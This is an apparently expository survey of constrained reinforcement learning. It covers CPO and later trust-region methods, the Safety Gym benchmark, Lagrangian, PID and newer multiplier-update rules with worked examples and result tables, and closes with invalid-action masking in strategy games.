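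Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far one update can exceed the limit. If the new policy solves the surrogate problem, then

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the size of the new policy's average cost advantage in the state where that average is largest. The bound does not accumulate over training, because each update measures the current cost again and compares it with the same d. But it assumes exact averages instead of estimates from a finite batch, and it does not cover recovery steps.

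With δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε when γ = 0.99, and about 5,600 times ε when γ = 0.995, the value used in the experiments. On one of the tasks, the limit was 10, and a robot that spent a whole 500-step episode in the forbidden area would have a discounted cost of about 184. If ε were just 0.1, the theorem would allow an excess of about 560, more than the robot could incur by breaking the rule at every step. To guarantee an excess of at most 1 with the same ε, δ would have to be about 300,000 times smaller, making each policy update about 560 times smaller.

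Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that penalises any KL divergence from the current policy. With exact estimates and a feasible starting policy, this update would never exceed the limit or lower the return. They set it aside because its steps would be too small when γ is close to 1. The theorem shows which quantities control the overshoot, but the case for CPO as a practical method depends on the experiments.

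### Circle and Gather

In the Circle task, a robot earns reward for running fast along a large circle and incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a central strip. The strip is 5 or 6 units wide and the circle is 20 or 30 units across, so most of the circle lies outside the strip. There are no walls, so the robot can locate the boundary only from the cost. In the Gather task, each apple gives a reward of 10 and each bomb incurs a cost of 1, and the expected cost per episode is limited to 0.1 or 0.2.

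Achiam and colleagues trained three simulated robots: a point that slides around a plane, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. They trained the humanoid only on Circle, which left five combinations of robot and task. Each policy was a network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. They repeated training with 5 random seeds for the point and 10 for the other robots, and each update used 50,000 or 100,000 steps of experience. TRPO, which ignores cost, exceeded the limit in all five cases, so the limits did rule out the behaviour with the highest return.

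CPO kept the cost approximately at the limit in every case, and almost exactly at it for the point robot. The primal-dual baseline used the same trust-region steps, so the main difference was how it set the multiplier. The baseline usually ended within the limit but did not stay there throughout training. With the ant on the Circle task, it roughly satisfied the limit until about update 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose sharply. An ant that can barely walk seldom leaves the strip, so presumably little had pushed the multiplier up by then. Once the ant could run, the multiplier needed to be higher, but it could not increase fast enough.

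Starting the multiplier high is one possible remedy. With a starting value of 1,000, the point robot respected the limit, but its return could be much lower. A high start would not necessarily prevent the ant's problem either, because the multiplier could fall during a long period within the limit and then be too low when the robot learned something new.

The experiments also tested fixed penalties. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the ant on the Circle task maximised its reward but incurred very high costs. With a penalty of 5, it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward. A penalty of 5 may be above the correct value, as the delivery robot's penalty was when it exceeded 10. The penalty may also have punished the ant's first clumsy movements before it had learned that running earns reward, which would make this partly an exploration difficulty. The experiment does not separate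 the two explanations. CPO avoids the second problem at the start of training, because λ is zero while the policy is well below its limit.

Most of the runs had an extra safety margin, which Achiam and colleagues call cost shaping. A second network learned to predict the chance of entering the forbidden area within the next 5 or 20 steps, and CPO added that chance to the cost. The cost then rises before the robot enters the area, and it varies smoothly instead of usually being zero. In the two ant tasks, shaping brought the true cost closer to its limit, although CPO nearly met the limit without it. The main comparison between CPO and the primal-dual baseline mostly plots the shaped cost rather than the true cost, because the algorithms were limiting the shaped cost.

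CPO still needed tuning. For the ant and the humanoid, the estimate of cost advantage had to give less weight to costs far in the future. Otherwise it greatly overstated the cost gradient, and the algorithm took unsafe steps. The baseline also needed tuning. Achiam and colleagues tried two learning rates for its multiplier and reported the better one.

Five tasks with one limit each are a narrow basis for ranking two families of methods. The 2017 paper argued that starting the multiplier high "is not adequate in general". After finding shortcomings in CPO on a larger benchmark, Achiam softened this to "may not be adequate" in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and called the comparison with primal-dual methods "complicated".

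### Later trust-region methods

*Projection-based constrained policy optimisation* (PCPO) first takes the best step for return, then moves the result back to the nearest point that satisfies the cost limit (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023, *GUARD*). In the hand example with c = 0, it would go to (0.71, 0.71) and then back to (0, 0.71). That gains 0.71 in return where CPO gains 1, because moving back undoes part of the first step and PCPO doesn't use the room this frees in the trust region. But PCPO needs no separate recovery step. With c = 1.2, it would end at (−1.2, 0.71), which is outside the trust region but brings the predicted cost all the way to the limit and loses only about half as much return as CPO's recovery step.

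*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) reran Circle and Gather with the point and the ant and added two tasks. Its algorithm, PCPO, was the only one that learned feasible policies on every task. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found a similar difference on harder navigation tasks. With a simulated car, CPO's recovery steps sometimes failed to reduce the cost, while PCPO's cost settled at the limit.

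Other successors simplified the update. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CPO as more mathematically structured but harder to implement than PPO-Lagrangian, a primal-dual method built on a popular and simpler policy update. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) adds that CPO is difficult to scale to larger networks and harder tasks because it depends on TRPO's update. According to *SB-TRPO*, FOCOPS solves almost the same problem as CPO but uses only first derivatives. FOCOPS first finds the best new action probabilities and then fits the network to them.

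A more basic problem is that CPO tends to swing back and forth across the limit. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) attribute this to noisy estimates of cost advantage and to the limit having no influence until the policy has almost reached it. The table above shows the second effect at c = −0.8, where CPO takes the same step it would take without a limit and uses up nearly all its allowance at once.

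Their method, C-TRPO, builds the limit into the measure of distance by adding a term to the KL divergence that grows without bound as the policy approaches the limit. In the exact version, this makes every policy in the trust region feasible. In practice, it adds curvature to H in the direction that raises cost. With their recommended settings and c = −0.8, the step in the hand example becomes (0.37, 0.83), so the cost rises by 0.37 instead of 0.71. At c = −0.5, the step becomes (0.29, 0.87), whereas CPO would have gone straight to the limit.

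Estimation errors can still push C-TRPO's policy over the cost limit. C-TRPO then takes recovery steps like CPO's, but continues until the cost is below 80 per cent of the limit. Milosevic and colleagues prove that with exact estimates and vanishingly small steps, a policy that starts feasible stays feasible and reaches the best feasible return.

They compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on eight simulated robot tasks, with five seeds each. One of their measures was the total excess over the limit during training, which Zhou and colleagues call "hard" violation. On average across the tasks, C-TRPO ended within the limit, unlike CPO. Its returns were close to the best, and its total excess was notably lower than that of the other high-return methods. One method had an even smaller excess, but it stayed so far below the limit that its return was lower.

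*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) addresses the noisy estimates instead. It keeps CPO's update but replaces the estimated cost advantage with one designed to correct for underestimated costs.

### The recovery step and a limit of zero

When the limit is zero, CPO's recovery step can prevent good behaviour. *SB-TRPO* demonstrates this with a small example. An agent can earn a reward only by choosing to enter a room, where one action is harmless and the other has a cost. The best policy always enters and takes the harmless action. But a policy that starts with some chance of the costly action is over the limit, so CPO begins with recovery steps, and one way to reduce cost is to enter less often. The probability of entering can therefore never rise above its starting value. If it starts at one half, the return never exceeds half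 of what the best policy earns.

SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed share, typically 75 per cent, of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, so the rest of the step can go towards return. In the last row of the hand example, the ideal version of this update would be (−0.75, 0.66), which lowers the return by 0.09 instead of 1. The practical version blends the best step for return with the best step for cost. It would give (−0.75, 0.10), which lowers the return by 0.65.

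On seven simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of zero, SB-TRPO and CPO differed greatly in return. With a car on the Circle task, both methods completed 99 per cent of episodes without any cost, but SB-TRPO had a return of 7.5 and CPO had 0.96. On the four hardest navigation tasks, CPO's returns were all negative and SB-TRPO's were all positive. However, CPO was safer on three of those four. Its share of cost-free episodes ranged from 77 to 93 per cent across them, against 66 to 79 per cent for SB-TRPO. Neither method came close to meeting a hard limit on these tasks. On a task with a one-legged hopping robot and a speed limit, CPO did as well as SB-TRPO and had no violations, so the recovery problem depends on the task.

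### Limiting the chance of a bad episode

All these methods limit an average. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) instead adapts CPO to require that the total cost C of an episode exceed a limit ℓ with probability at most p. CPO can already handle this requirement if each episode is given a cost of 1 when C exceeds ℓ and 0 otherwise. But with p = 0.02, only about two episodes in a hundred would have a nonzero cost, so estimates from a batch would be very noisy.

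Their method, Canary, uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the total cost instead, to which every episode contributes. Cantelli's inequality states that, for any distribution and any t > 0,

P(C − μ ≥ t) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²).

Setting t = ℓ − μ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most p gives

(1/p − 1) σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)².

For p = 0.02, the mean must be at least 7 standard deviations below the limit. If the limit ℓ is 150 and the standard deviation σ is 10, the mean can be at most 80. If costs were assumed to follow a bell curve, the mean could be about 129.

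The standard deviation depends on the square of the total cost, which is not a sum of separate costs for each step. To handle this, Canary adds the cost so far, y, to the state. A step with cost c then adds c² + 2yc to the square. For costs of 2 and then 3, this gives 4 + (9 + 12) = 25, which equals (2 + 3)². CPO's methods can then estimate the square like any other cost.

Canary also recovers more gradually. If no policy in the trust region brings the mean cost down to ℓ, it reduces the mean cost. If some policy does, but none also satisfies the Cantelli condition, it reduces the violation of that condition while keeping the mean cost within ℓ. Otherwise it improves the return. Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's bound to this update, but the bound again contains 1/(1 − γ)², so it gives no guarantee for their experiments, which do not discount costs.

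The tests of Canary used p = 0.02 and 30 seeds on three tasks: an ant with a limited battery (EcoAnt), a robot that must reach targets among hazards (PointGoal) and a small frozen lake with icy tiles (IcyLake). CPO used the 0-or-1 cost described above. CVaR-CPO limits the average cost of the worst episodes. The results cover the second half of training, and a seed counts as meeting the target if at most 2 per cent of its episodes exceeded the limit.

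| Task | Method | Episodes over the limit | Seeds meeting the target | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
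| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary was at least as reliable as every other method on each task, but its returns were 30 to 67 per cent lower than CPO's. CPO earned part of that extra return by breaking the limit. However, CVaR-CPO met the target just as often as Canary on PointGoal and had a higher return, so Canary was more conservative than necessary on that task.

Much of this caution comes from Cantelli's inequality, which has to hold for every possible distribution. For the 2 per cent target, it requires the mean to be 7 standard deviations below the limit. No seed fully met this condition on EcoAnt or PointGoal, where the mean was typically about 6 and 5 standard deviations below the limit respectively, but most runs still met the target. Assuming a normal distribution would have underestimated the risk by far more than the inequality overestimated it. Under that assumption,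 about one EcoAnt episode in a billion would exceed the limit, but the actual rate was about two million times higher.

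## Safety Gym and the later tests of Lagrangian methods

The 2017 experiments with CPO covered only five combinations of robot and task, and different research groups tested their methods on different tasks. In November 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a shared set of simulated environments for comparing constrained agents. Achiam had led the work on CPO, but *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, reported that it did worse in Safety Gym than simpler primal-dual methods, which this literature usually calls Lagrangian methods.

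### Eighteen environments and three measures

Each environment combines a robot, a task and a difficulty level. Point is a simple robot that turns and moves on a plane, Car steers by driving two wheels separately, and Doggo has four legs and twelve joints. In the Goal task the robot travels to a series of targets, in Button it presses whichever button is highlighted, and in Push it moves a box to a target. Level 1 has some unsafe objects and level 2 has many more. The three robots, three tasks and two levels make 18 environments. Another nine have no unsafe objects, so researchers can check separately whether an agent can learn the task.

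The unsafe objects include danger zones on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving "gremlins". Any step with an unsafe contact has a cost of 1, which the environment returns separately from the reward. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe route and has to use its sensors. The robot earns small bonuses for approaching its target, so rewards are not sparse.

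Ray and colleagues measure an agent's final return, its final cost per episode and its cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit in their experiments is 25 per episode, so a run that averages exactly the limit has a cost rate of 0.025. The cost rate shows how much harm an agent does while it learns, but it does not reveal instability, because a run that alternates between costs of 5 and 45 has the same rate as one that stays at 25. They rank any agent that exceeds the limit below every agent that meets it, whatever the returns.

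### The 2019 scores

The comparison covered PPO and TRPO without a limit, the Lagrangian version of each, and CPO. Every combination of algorithm and environment was run with three random seeds. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. The scores below are relative to unconstrained PPO, which scores 1 on every measure. "Excess" is how far the final cost exceeds the limit.

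| Agent | Return, all 18 | Excess, all 18 | Cost rate, all 18 | Return, Doggo | Excess, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.51 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 1.07 |

The Lagrangian agents removed almost all of the excess, while CPO removed only about 40 per cent of it. CPO's higher return therefore came from policies that broke the limit. Its cost rate was also more than twice theirs, so it did more harm during training, the problem it was designed to solve.

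Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO's updates and infer that these environments are harder than the ones in earlier tests. But the Lagrangian methods also rely on approximations, so the difference probably lies in how each method responds when a correction is too weak. CPO calculates its multiplier from scratch at every update, so if biased estimates keep the cost at 40, it keeps making a correction of about the same strength. A Lagrangian method keeps raising its multiplier while the measured cost is above the limit, until the correction is strong enough.

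The comparison was not entirely fair, because it left out cost shaping, the learned warning signal that had brought CPO closer to the limit in 2017. Ray and colleagues also tuned the algorithms by hand and caution that each might be able to score better. The result still held up on the GUARD benchmark, where Zhao and colleagues found Lagrangian methods the safest overall, although these methods had trouble earning reward with robot arms. Methods of CPO's type kept high returns but became less safe on more complex robots.

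The Doggo results show that staying within a limit is a separate difficulty from finding good behaviour. Unconstrained agents learned to walk and scored well, so the task was learnable, but the Lagrangian agents kept to the limit and earned almost no return. With Point, TRPO-Lagrangian kept 57 per cent of PPO's return within almost the same limit, so the need to avoid clutter doesn't explain the failure by itself. The pressure to avoid contact interfered with learning to walk safely, but the benchmark doesn't show how.

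### Constraints as safety specifications

Ray and colleagues also proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state safety requirements. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Safety Gym* (2019), illustrates the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

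They argue, as Ramirez and colleagues later did at length, that nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. They add that even a penalty that gives a safe final policy doesn't guarantee safety during training. A limit, unlike a weighted sum of objectives, also expresses that reducing a hazard beyond a certain point makes the system no safer in any useful sense.

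This matches how engineers work. Achiam notes that nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers identify hazards, set conditions for a system and verify that it meets them. He thinks AI safety researchers risk reinventing these practices because so few know about them.

Ray and colleagues report a serious objection, that constraints move the alignment problem without solving it. Many researchers regard alignment, meaning getting an agent to do what its users intend, as the central problem, and a badly designed reward is one way to fail at it. A constrained agent also needs a cost function, which could be badly designed too.

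The Safety Gym paper argues that constraints work alongside methods that learn objectives from human judgements, because those methods can learn costs as well as rewards. It also conjectures that separating "do" from "don't" makes safety requirements easier to learn and reuse. For example, a reward for assembling one product is little help in learning to assemble another, but a cost for striking a person applies to both tasks.

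The reply supports keeping cost separate from reward, but it doesn't remove the objection. An agent can meet its limit while causing harm that the cost leaves out. In Safety Gym's level 1 Goal environments, for example, hitting a vase has no cost, so a robot could knock it over in every episode and still count as safe. Ray and colleagues left learned costs and transfer between tasks to future work, so their experiments don't test the conjecture.

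Achiam considers the benchmark useful for judging a learning procedure, but not for judging whether a real system is safe to deploy, because its hazards are crude stand-ins for real ones. He writes that even the best constrained algorithm could not make a system give reliable medical advice if nobody had first assembled correct medical data and ways to evaluate the answers.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

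Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the usual Lagrangian update is what engineers call integral control. The multiplier is proportional to the accumulated difference between the cost and the limit. This accumulation lets the method overcome persistent errors, but it also makes the method overshoot. The multiplier keeps rising until the cost has come back to the limit. By then it is too high, and it falls only while the cost is below the limit.

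PID control adds a proportional term that responds to the current violation and a derivative term that responds to a rising cost. In each round, the algorithm calculates

Δ = J_C − d,

I ← max(0, I + Δ),

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D max(0, J_C − previous J_C)).

The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of the terms. If K_P and K_D are zero, this is the ordinary primal-dual update.

Suppose the limit is 25 and the correct value of the multiplier λ is 1. The policy changes gradually, so the cost changes by 10 × (1 − λ) per round. It rises by 10 when λ is 0 and falls by 10 when λ is 2. Training starts at a cost of 5, with I at zero. K_I is 0.1 in all three versions, and K_P and K_D are each 0.05 when used. All three reach the limit in round 3. Each cell gives the cost, followed by λ in brackets.

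| Round | Integral only | Integral and proportional | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 (0) | 25 (0) | 25 (0.50) |
| 4 | 35 (1.00) | 35 (1.50) | 30 (1.00) |
| 5 | 35 (2.00) | 30 (1.75) | 30 (1.25) |
| 6 | 25 (2.00) | 22.5 (1.13) | 27.5 (1.38) |
| 7 | 15 (1.00) | 21.3 (0.69) | 23.8 (1.06) |
| 8 | 15 (0) | 24.4 (0.78) | 23.1 (0.84) |
| 9 | 25 (0) | 26.6 (1.05) | 24.7 (0.97) |
| 10 | 35 (1.00) | 26.1 (1.13) | 25.0 (0.92) |

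With integral control alone, the cost is back at the limit in round 6, but λ is still 2, so the cost drops to 15. In round 9 the cost is at the limit again, but λ is 0, so the cost climbs back to 35. The cycle repeats every six rounds, and λ always peaks one round after the cost. In real training, the shape of the return and cost functions usually damps the swings somewhat, so they can fade.

The proportional term raises the multiplier as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as the cost comes down, which damps the swings. The derivative term acts even earlier because it responds to the cost rising. In round 3 the cost has only just reached the limit, but λ is already 0.5, and the peak is 30 instead of 35. The integral term is still necessary because once the cost has settled at 25, the other two terms are zero and only the accumulated total can hold the multiplier at 1.

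### PID control in practice

Stooke and colleagues added this rule to PPO and tested it in Safety Gym. On the level 1 Button task with the Doggo robot, the cost swung widely under the ordinary method at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Adding a proportional term damped the swings, and adding a derivative term removed the initial overshoot.

A faster integral update also reduced the swings, but with K_I at 0.1, the multiplier jumped between extremes from one update to the next, and the final return fell. Adding the proportional term allowed a slower integral update and a steadier multiplier, so the agent could keep improving its reward. In four environments, with four runs per setting, the proportional term reduced the total excess during training for all values of K_I below 0.1.

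They also rescaled the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. Without this step, multiplying every reward by 10 makes the correct multiplier ten times larger, so the three constants would need retuning even though the best policy is unchanged. After the rescaling, learning was nearly identical when they made the rewards ten times larger or smaller.

Later results with PID control have been mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. In its test with a car on the Goal task, PID control had a lower average cost during training (13.7 against 16.7), but the costliest 1 per cent of its episodes cost at least 83, against 64 for TRPO-Lagrangian. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that PID control still oscillates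 because it is sensitive to its settings and responds late. They replace it with active disturbance rejection control, another engineering technique, and report 74 per cent fewer violations in their best case.

### Do automatic updates find a good multiplier?

Knowing what the best fixed multiplier would have achieved helps in judging an automatic update. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues measured this in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a newer suite that includes versions of the Safety Gym tasks. Four were navigation tasks with the Point robot, and the other four rewarded simulated walking or hopping robots for moving fast but set a cost on excessive speed. For each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten seeds per multiplier, and plotted returns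 against costs.

The curves of return against cost differed greatly in shape between tasks. For the Point robot on the Circle task, allowing more cost raised the return steeply up to a cost of about 20 and barely at all after that. On the Button task, each extra unit of cost raised the return by roughly the same amount throughout. For the one-legged Hopper, the curve was steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300 and then steep again. A limit of 25 can therefore be very restrictive on one task and unimportant on another. The best multiplier also differed between tasks, and results at the same multiplier often varied widely between random seeds.

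Spoor and colleagues then compared the ordinary update, PID control and a fixed multiplier chosen from the curves for each limit. They tested two limits per task, which gave 16 comparisons and brought the total to 2,480 training runs. The table shows how often each method's average cost met the limit, and how often it had the highest return among the methods that met it.

| Method | Met the limit | Highest return within the limit |
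|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update | 12 of 16 | 7 |
| PID control | 9 of 16 | 6 |
| Best fixed multiplier | 9 of 16 | 2 |

No method met the limit in the remaining comparison. The ordinary update failed four times, each by a small margin, with costs between 25.4 and 27.8 against a limit of 25. So automatic updates find usable multipliers, and they meet the limit at least as often as a fixed value chosen after 250 training runs. The fixed values were imperfect, partly because Spoor and colleagues read them off smoothed curves. On the Circle task with a limit of 25, for example, the chosen multiplier produced a cost of only 4.8.

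Whether the ordinary update or PID control met the limit on more navigation tasks depended on the limit, so a test at a single limit could have favoured either. At a limit of 10, the ordinary update met it on all four tasks and PID control on one. At a limit of 25, the ordinary update met it on only one task and PID control on three.

However, this was a weak test of PID control. Spoor and colleagues used one setting, with no derivative term and a K_P of 0.0001, whereas Stooke and colleagues had used K_P values of 0.25 and 1. At 0.0001, a cost 100 above the limit adds only 0.01 to the multiplier. Results also varied across seeds, so a method can meet the limit on average while many individual runs break it. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

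### CSPO: correcting by the slope of the cost

The right strength of correction also depends on how sharply the cost responds to the policy's parameters. Suppose the cost is 10 above the limit and changes by 2 for each unit of movement in the parameters. The policy must then move 5 units to return to the limit. If the cost changes by 20 per unit instead, half a unit is enough, and a larger step would overshoot. The ordinary multiplier is not adjusted for this sensitivity.

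Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a correction that does. Whenever the predicted cost is above the limit, their method replaces the multiplier λ with

λ + α × (excess cost) / (slope of the cost)²,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the excess the correction aims to remove. The extra term behaves like a proportional term that switches on only above the limit and adjusts its own strength. It vanishes once the policy is feasible, so it doesn't change which policy is optimal.

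CSPO was tested against eleven other methods on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. Five tasks limited a robot's speed and four involved navigation. CSPO's typical cost met the limit on all nine. PPO-Lagrangian's met it on five and usually exceeded it slightly on the other four.

CSPO had the best return within the limit on all four navigation tasks, though its lead over ordinary PPO-Lagrangian was often small. On the Goal task with the Point robot, for example, CSPO scored 23.8 and PPO-Lagrangian scored 21.8. CSPO did clearly worse than some rivals with the two-legged HalfCheetah, where its return was 2,008, compared with 2,871 for FOCOPS and 2,798 for PID control, which both stayed within the limit.

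Belouadah and colleagues also measured how long each violation lasted. CSPO generally broke the limit less often than the other methods and recovered quickly, but recovery took longer where the slope was steep and the correction deliberately gentle. For a simulated humanoid, recovery took about 2.3 rounds of training on flat stretches and 6.2 on steep ones. The method also depends on accurate estimates of the slope, which are hard to get when costs are rare or sudden. α still needed tuning, and Belouadah and colleagues used 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for the speed tasks.

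### Structural dual adaptation

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDLA, a method that gives the imaginary opponent in the Lagrangian a different problem, whose solution changes smoothly with the cost. In the original problem, the opponent's best choice of multiplier jumps from zero to the highest permitted value as soon as the cost passes the limit. The ordinary update avoids this jump by moving the multiplier in small steps, which creates the delay.

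In each round, SDLA chooses the multiplier that satisfies

λ = β (c + m − d),

unless this falls outside the permitted range. Here c is the average cost of the current batch of episodes, and m is a second average that gives more weight to episodes with a high return and a low cost. The constant β sets the strength of the response. If every episode costs the same, m equals c and the multiplier becomes positive once the cost passes half the limit. With their setting of β = 0.1 and a limit of 25, a cost of 20 gives a multiplier of 1.5, so the pressure builds up before any violation.

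SDLA keeps no running total of past violations, so it can't overshoot as an integral update does. It also loses the property that made Lagrangian methods reliable in 2019. If the correct multiplier were 5 and every episode had the same cost, SDLA would produce that multiplier only at a cost of 37.5, well above the limit. If the correct multiplier were 1, it would settle at a cost of 17.5 and leave some of the allowance unused. Yu and colleagues prove that their method finds the exact optimum when β has the right value, but that value depends on the optimal multiplier, which is unknown in advance. They also prove bounds on the violation for problems small enough to list every state.

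The fixed β worked well in practice. On five speed tasks with a limit of 25 and five seeds, SDLA built on PPO met the limit every time and had the highest return among the feasible PPO-based methods on four. Several margins were small. With the two-legged Walker2d, for example, SDLA scored 3,147 and FOCOPS 3,117. The difference was much clearer during training, when PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit in 38.7 per cent of updates with the Ant robot and 41.7 per cent with Walker2d, compared with 6.7 and 13.0 per cent for SDLA.

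SDLA's multiplier moved about ten times as much per update as PPO-Lagrangian's, so a steadier multiplier does not explain these steadier costs. Penalising early does not fully explain them either, because a variant that began to penalise at half the limit, but ignored the current average cost, broke the limit in 24.8 per cent of updates with Ant.

Yu and colleagues also used HASARD, a benchmark in which agents see only first-person images. It has six tasks at three levels of difficulty, with cost limits of 5 or 50. SDLA was the only method whose average cost met the limit in all 18 settings, and in each it had the highest return of the methods that met the limit. PID control met the limit in nine settings and exceeded it by no more than 5 per cent in the other nine, so counting only passes exaggerates the gap between the two methods.

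The largest gain on HASARD is hard to attribute to better handling of the limit. On the easiest level of the Armament Burden task, SDLA had a return of 19.5 and PID control 9.0, but PPO with no limit had only 9.7. Removing a limit can't lower the best possible return, so unconstrained PPO must have failed to find the better behaviour. SDLA's penalty may have steered exploration usefully, or its training may have differed in some other way. The baseline results came from archived runs, with three seeds instead of five.

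### Which method is best?

Comparing the three recent studies makes the new methods look less dominant. All three tested PPO-Lagrangian on the same three robots with a limit of 25. The table gives PPO-Lagrangian's return in each study, followed by the returns of the new methods in their own papers.

| Robot | PPO-Lagrangian, Spoor and colleagues | PPO-Lagrangian, Belouadah and colleagues | PPO-Lagrangian, Yu and colleagues | CSPO | SDLA |
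|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,683 | 607 | 962 | 1,692 | 1,682 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,746 | 1,841 | 2,940 | 2,008 | 3,027 |
| Ant | 3,387 (cost 27.8) | 3,134 | 3,206 | 3,232 | 3,200 |

All of these results met the limit except the one marked. On Hopper, both new methods nearly doubled or tripled the return of the PPO-Lagrangian runs in their own papers, but Spoor and colleagues got the same return from the ordinary method. Spoor and colleagues trained large networks for 35 million steps, while Belouadah and colleagues trained small ones for 10 million and reported an average that excludes extreme results. Differences in training can evidently matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

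Results for PID control vary even more. In experiments by Spoor and colleagues, it had a return of 24.7 and a cost of 30.8 with the Point robot on the Goal task, again with a limit of 25. In those by Belouadah and colleagues, it met the limit almost exactly but had a return of only 6.4. Neither study tuned it separately for each task, so it is unclear how well it could perform with such tuning.

CSPO and SDLA have not been compared with each other, and SDLA's violations during training were compared in detail only with those of PPO-Lagrangian. Both papers also ranked methods at a single limit per task, although Spoor and colleagues had found that changing the limit can change which method ranks first. They recommend testing at two or three limits for each task, such as 5, 200 and 400 for Hopper. The evidence that faster feedback reduces violations during training is fairly strong, because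 Stooke, Belouadah and Yu, with their respective colleagues, each found this using a different update rule. It is not yet known whether any of these rules gives a better final policy than a well-tuned ordinary update.

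## Blocking invalid moves in strategy and dungeon games

All the methods so far let the agent take an action that counts against a limit and correct the policy afterwards. Games have many limits that don't need this, because a program can tell in advance whether a move is allowed. An AI player of the online battle game Dota 2 chooses from 1,837,080 possible actions, but at any moment most are invalid. For example, it can't buy an item without enough gold. Such a rule is a hard limit that applies at every step, and an action mask enforces it by giving forbidden actions zero probability.

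The best-known game-playing systems routinely used masks, but their developers described the masks in only a few sentences. Huang and Ontañón (2020) worked out how masking affects learning and tested it against penalties in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*.

### Masking one action out of four

Their example has one state, four actions and a reward that is always 1. The policy network gives each action a score l(a), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

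π(a) = exp(l(a)) / Σ exp(l(b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b. With four equal scores, each action has a probability of 0.25. Suppose the agent picks the first action and receives its reward. The policy gradient then raises that action's score in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and lowers each of the others in proportion to 0.25.

Now suppose the third action is invalid. Before the softmax is applied, the mask replaces that action's score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000. Its probability becomes practically zero, and the other three rise to 0.33 each.

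| | First action | Second | Third (invalid) | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without a mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Update after choosing the first | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with a mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Update after choosing the first | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The mask also removes the third action's gradient. Its original score no longer affects the probabilities, so that score contributes nothing to the update.

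This update is still a true policy gradient for the masked policy, even though the mask comes from the rules of the game and not from the network. The policy gradient theorem requires the action probabilities to be differentiable with respect to the network's parameters. The masked probabilities meet this requirement because, in any given state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The proof does not cover how the network would behave without its mask.

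It is easy to choose actions from the masked probabilities but mistakenly calculate the update from the unmasked ones, an error Huang and Ontañón call naive masking. In the example, all three valid actions earn the same reward, so no change to the policy would help, and the correct updates average zero. The naive updates average +0.08 for each valid action and −0.25 for the invalid one, whose score keeps falling even though the agent never takes it. The error doesn't show in that state because the mask blocks the action anyway, but the network uses the same parameters in other states, so the updates can also lower the action's score where it is valid.

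### Harvesting resources in μRTS

Huang and Ontañón ran their tests in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game on a grid. The agent earned 1 point each time a worker harvested a resource and another when the worker returned it to base. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps. An action has eight parts, including which map cell holds the unit to command, what the unit should do and which cell to attack. On a 24×24 map, these parts combine into about 3 billion actions. The network scores the options for each part separately, so it needs only 1,188 outputs.

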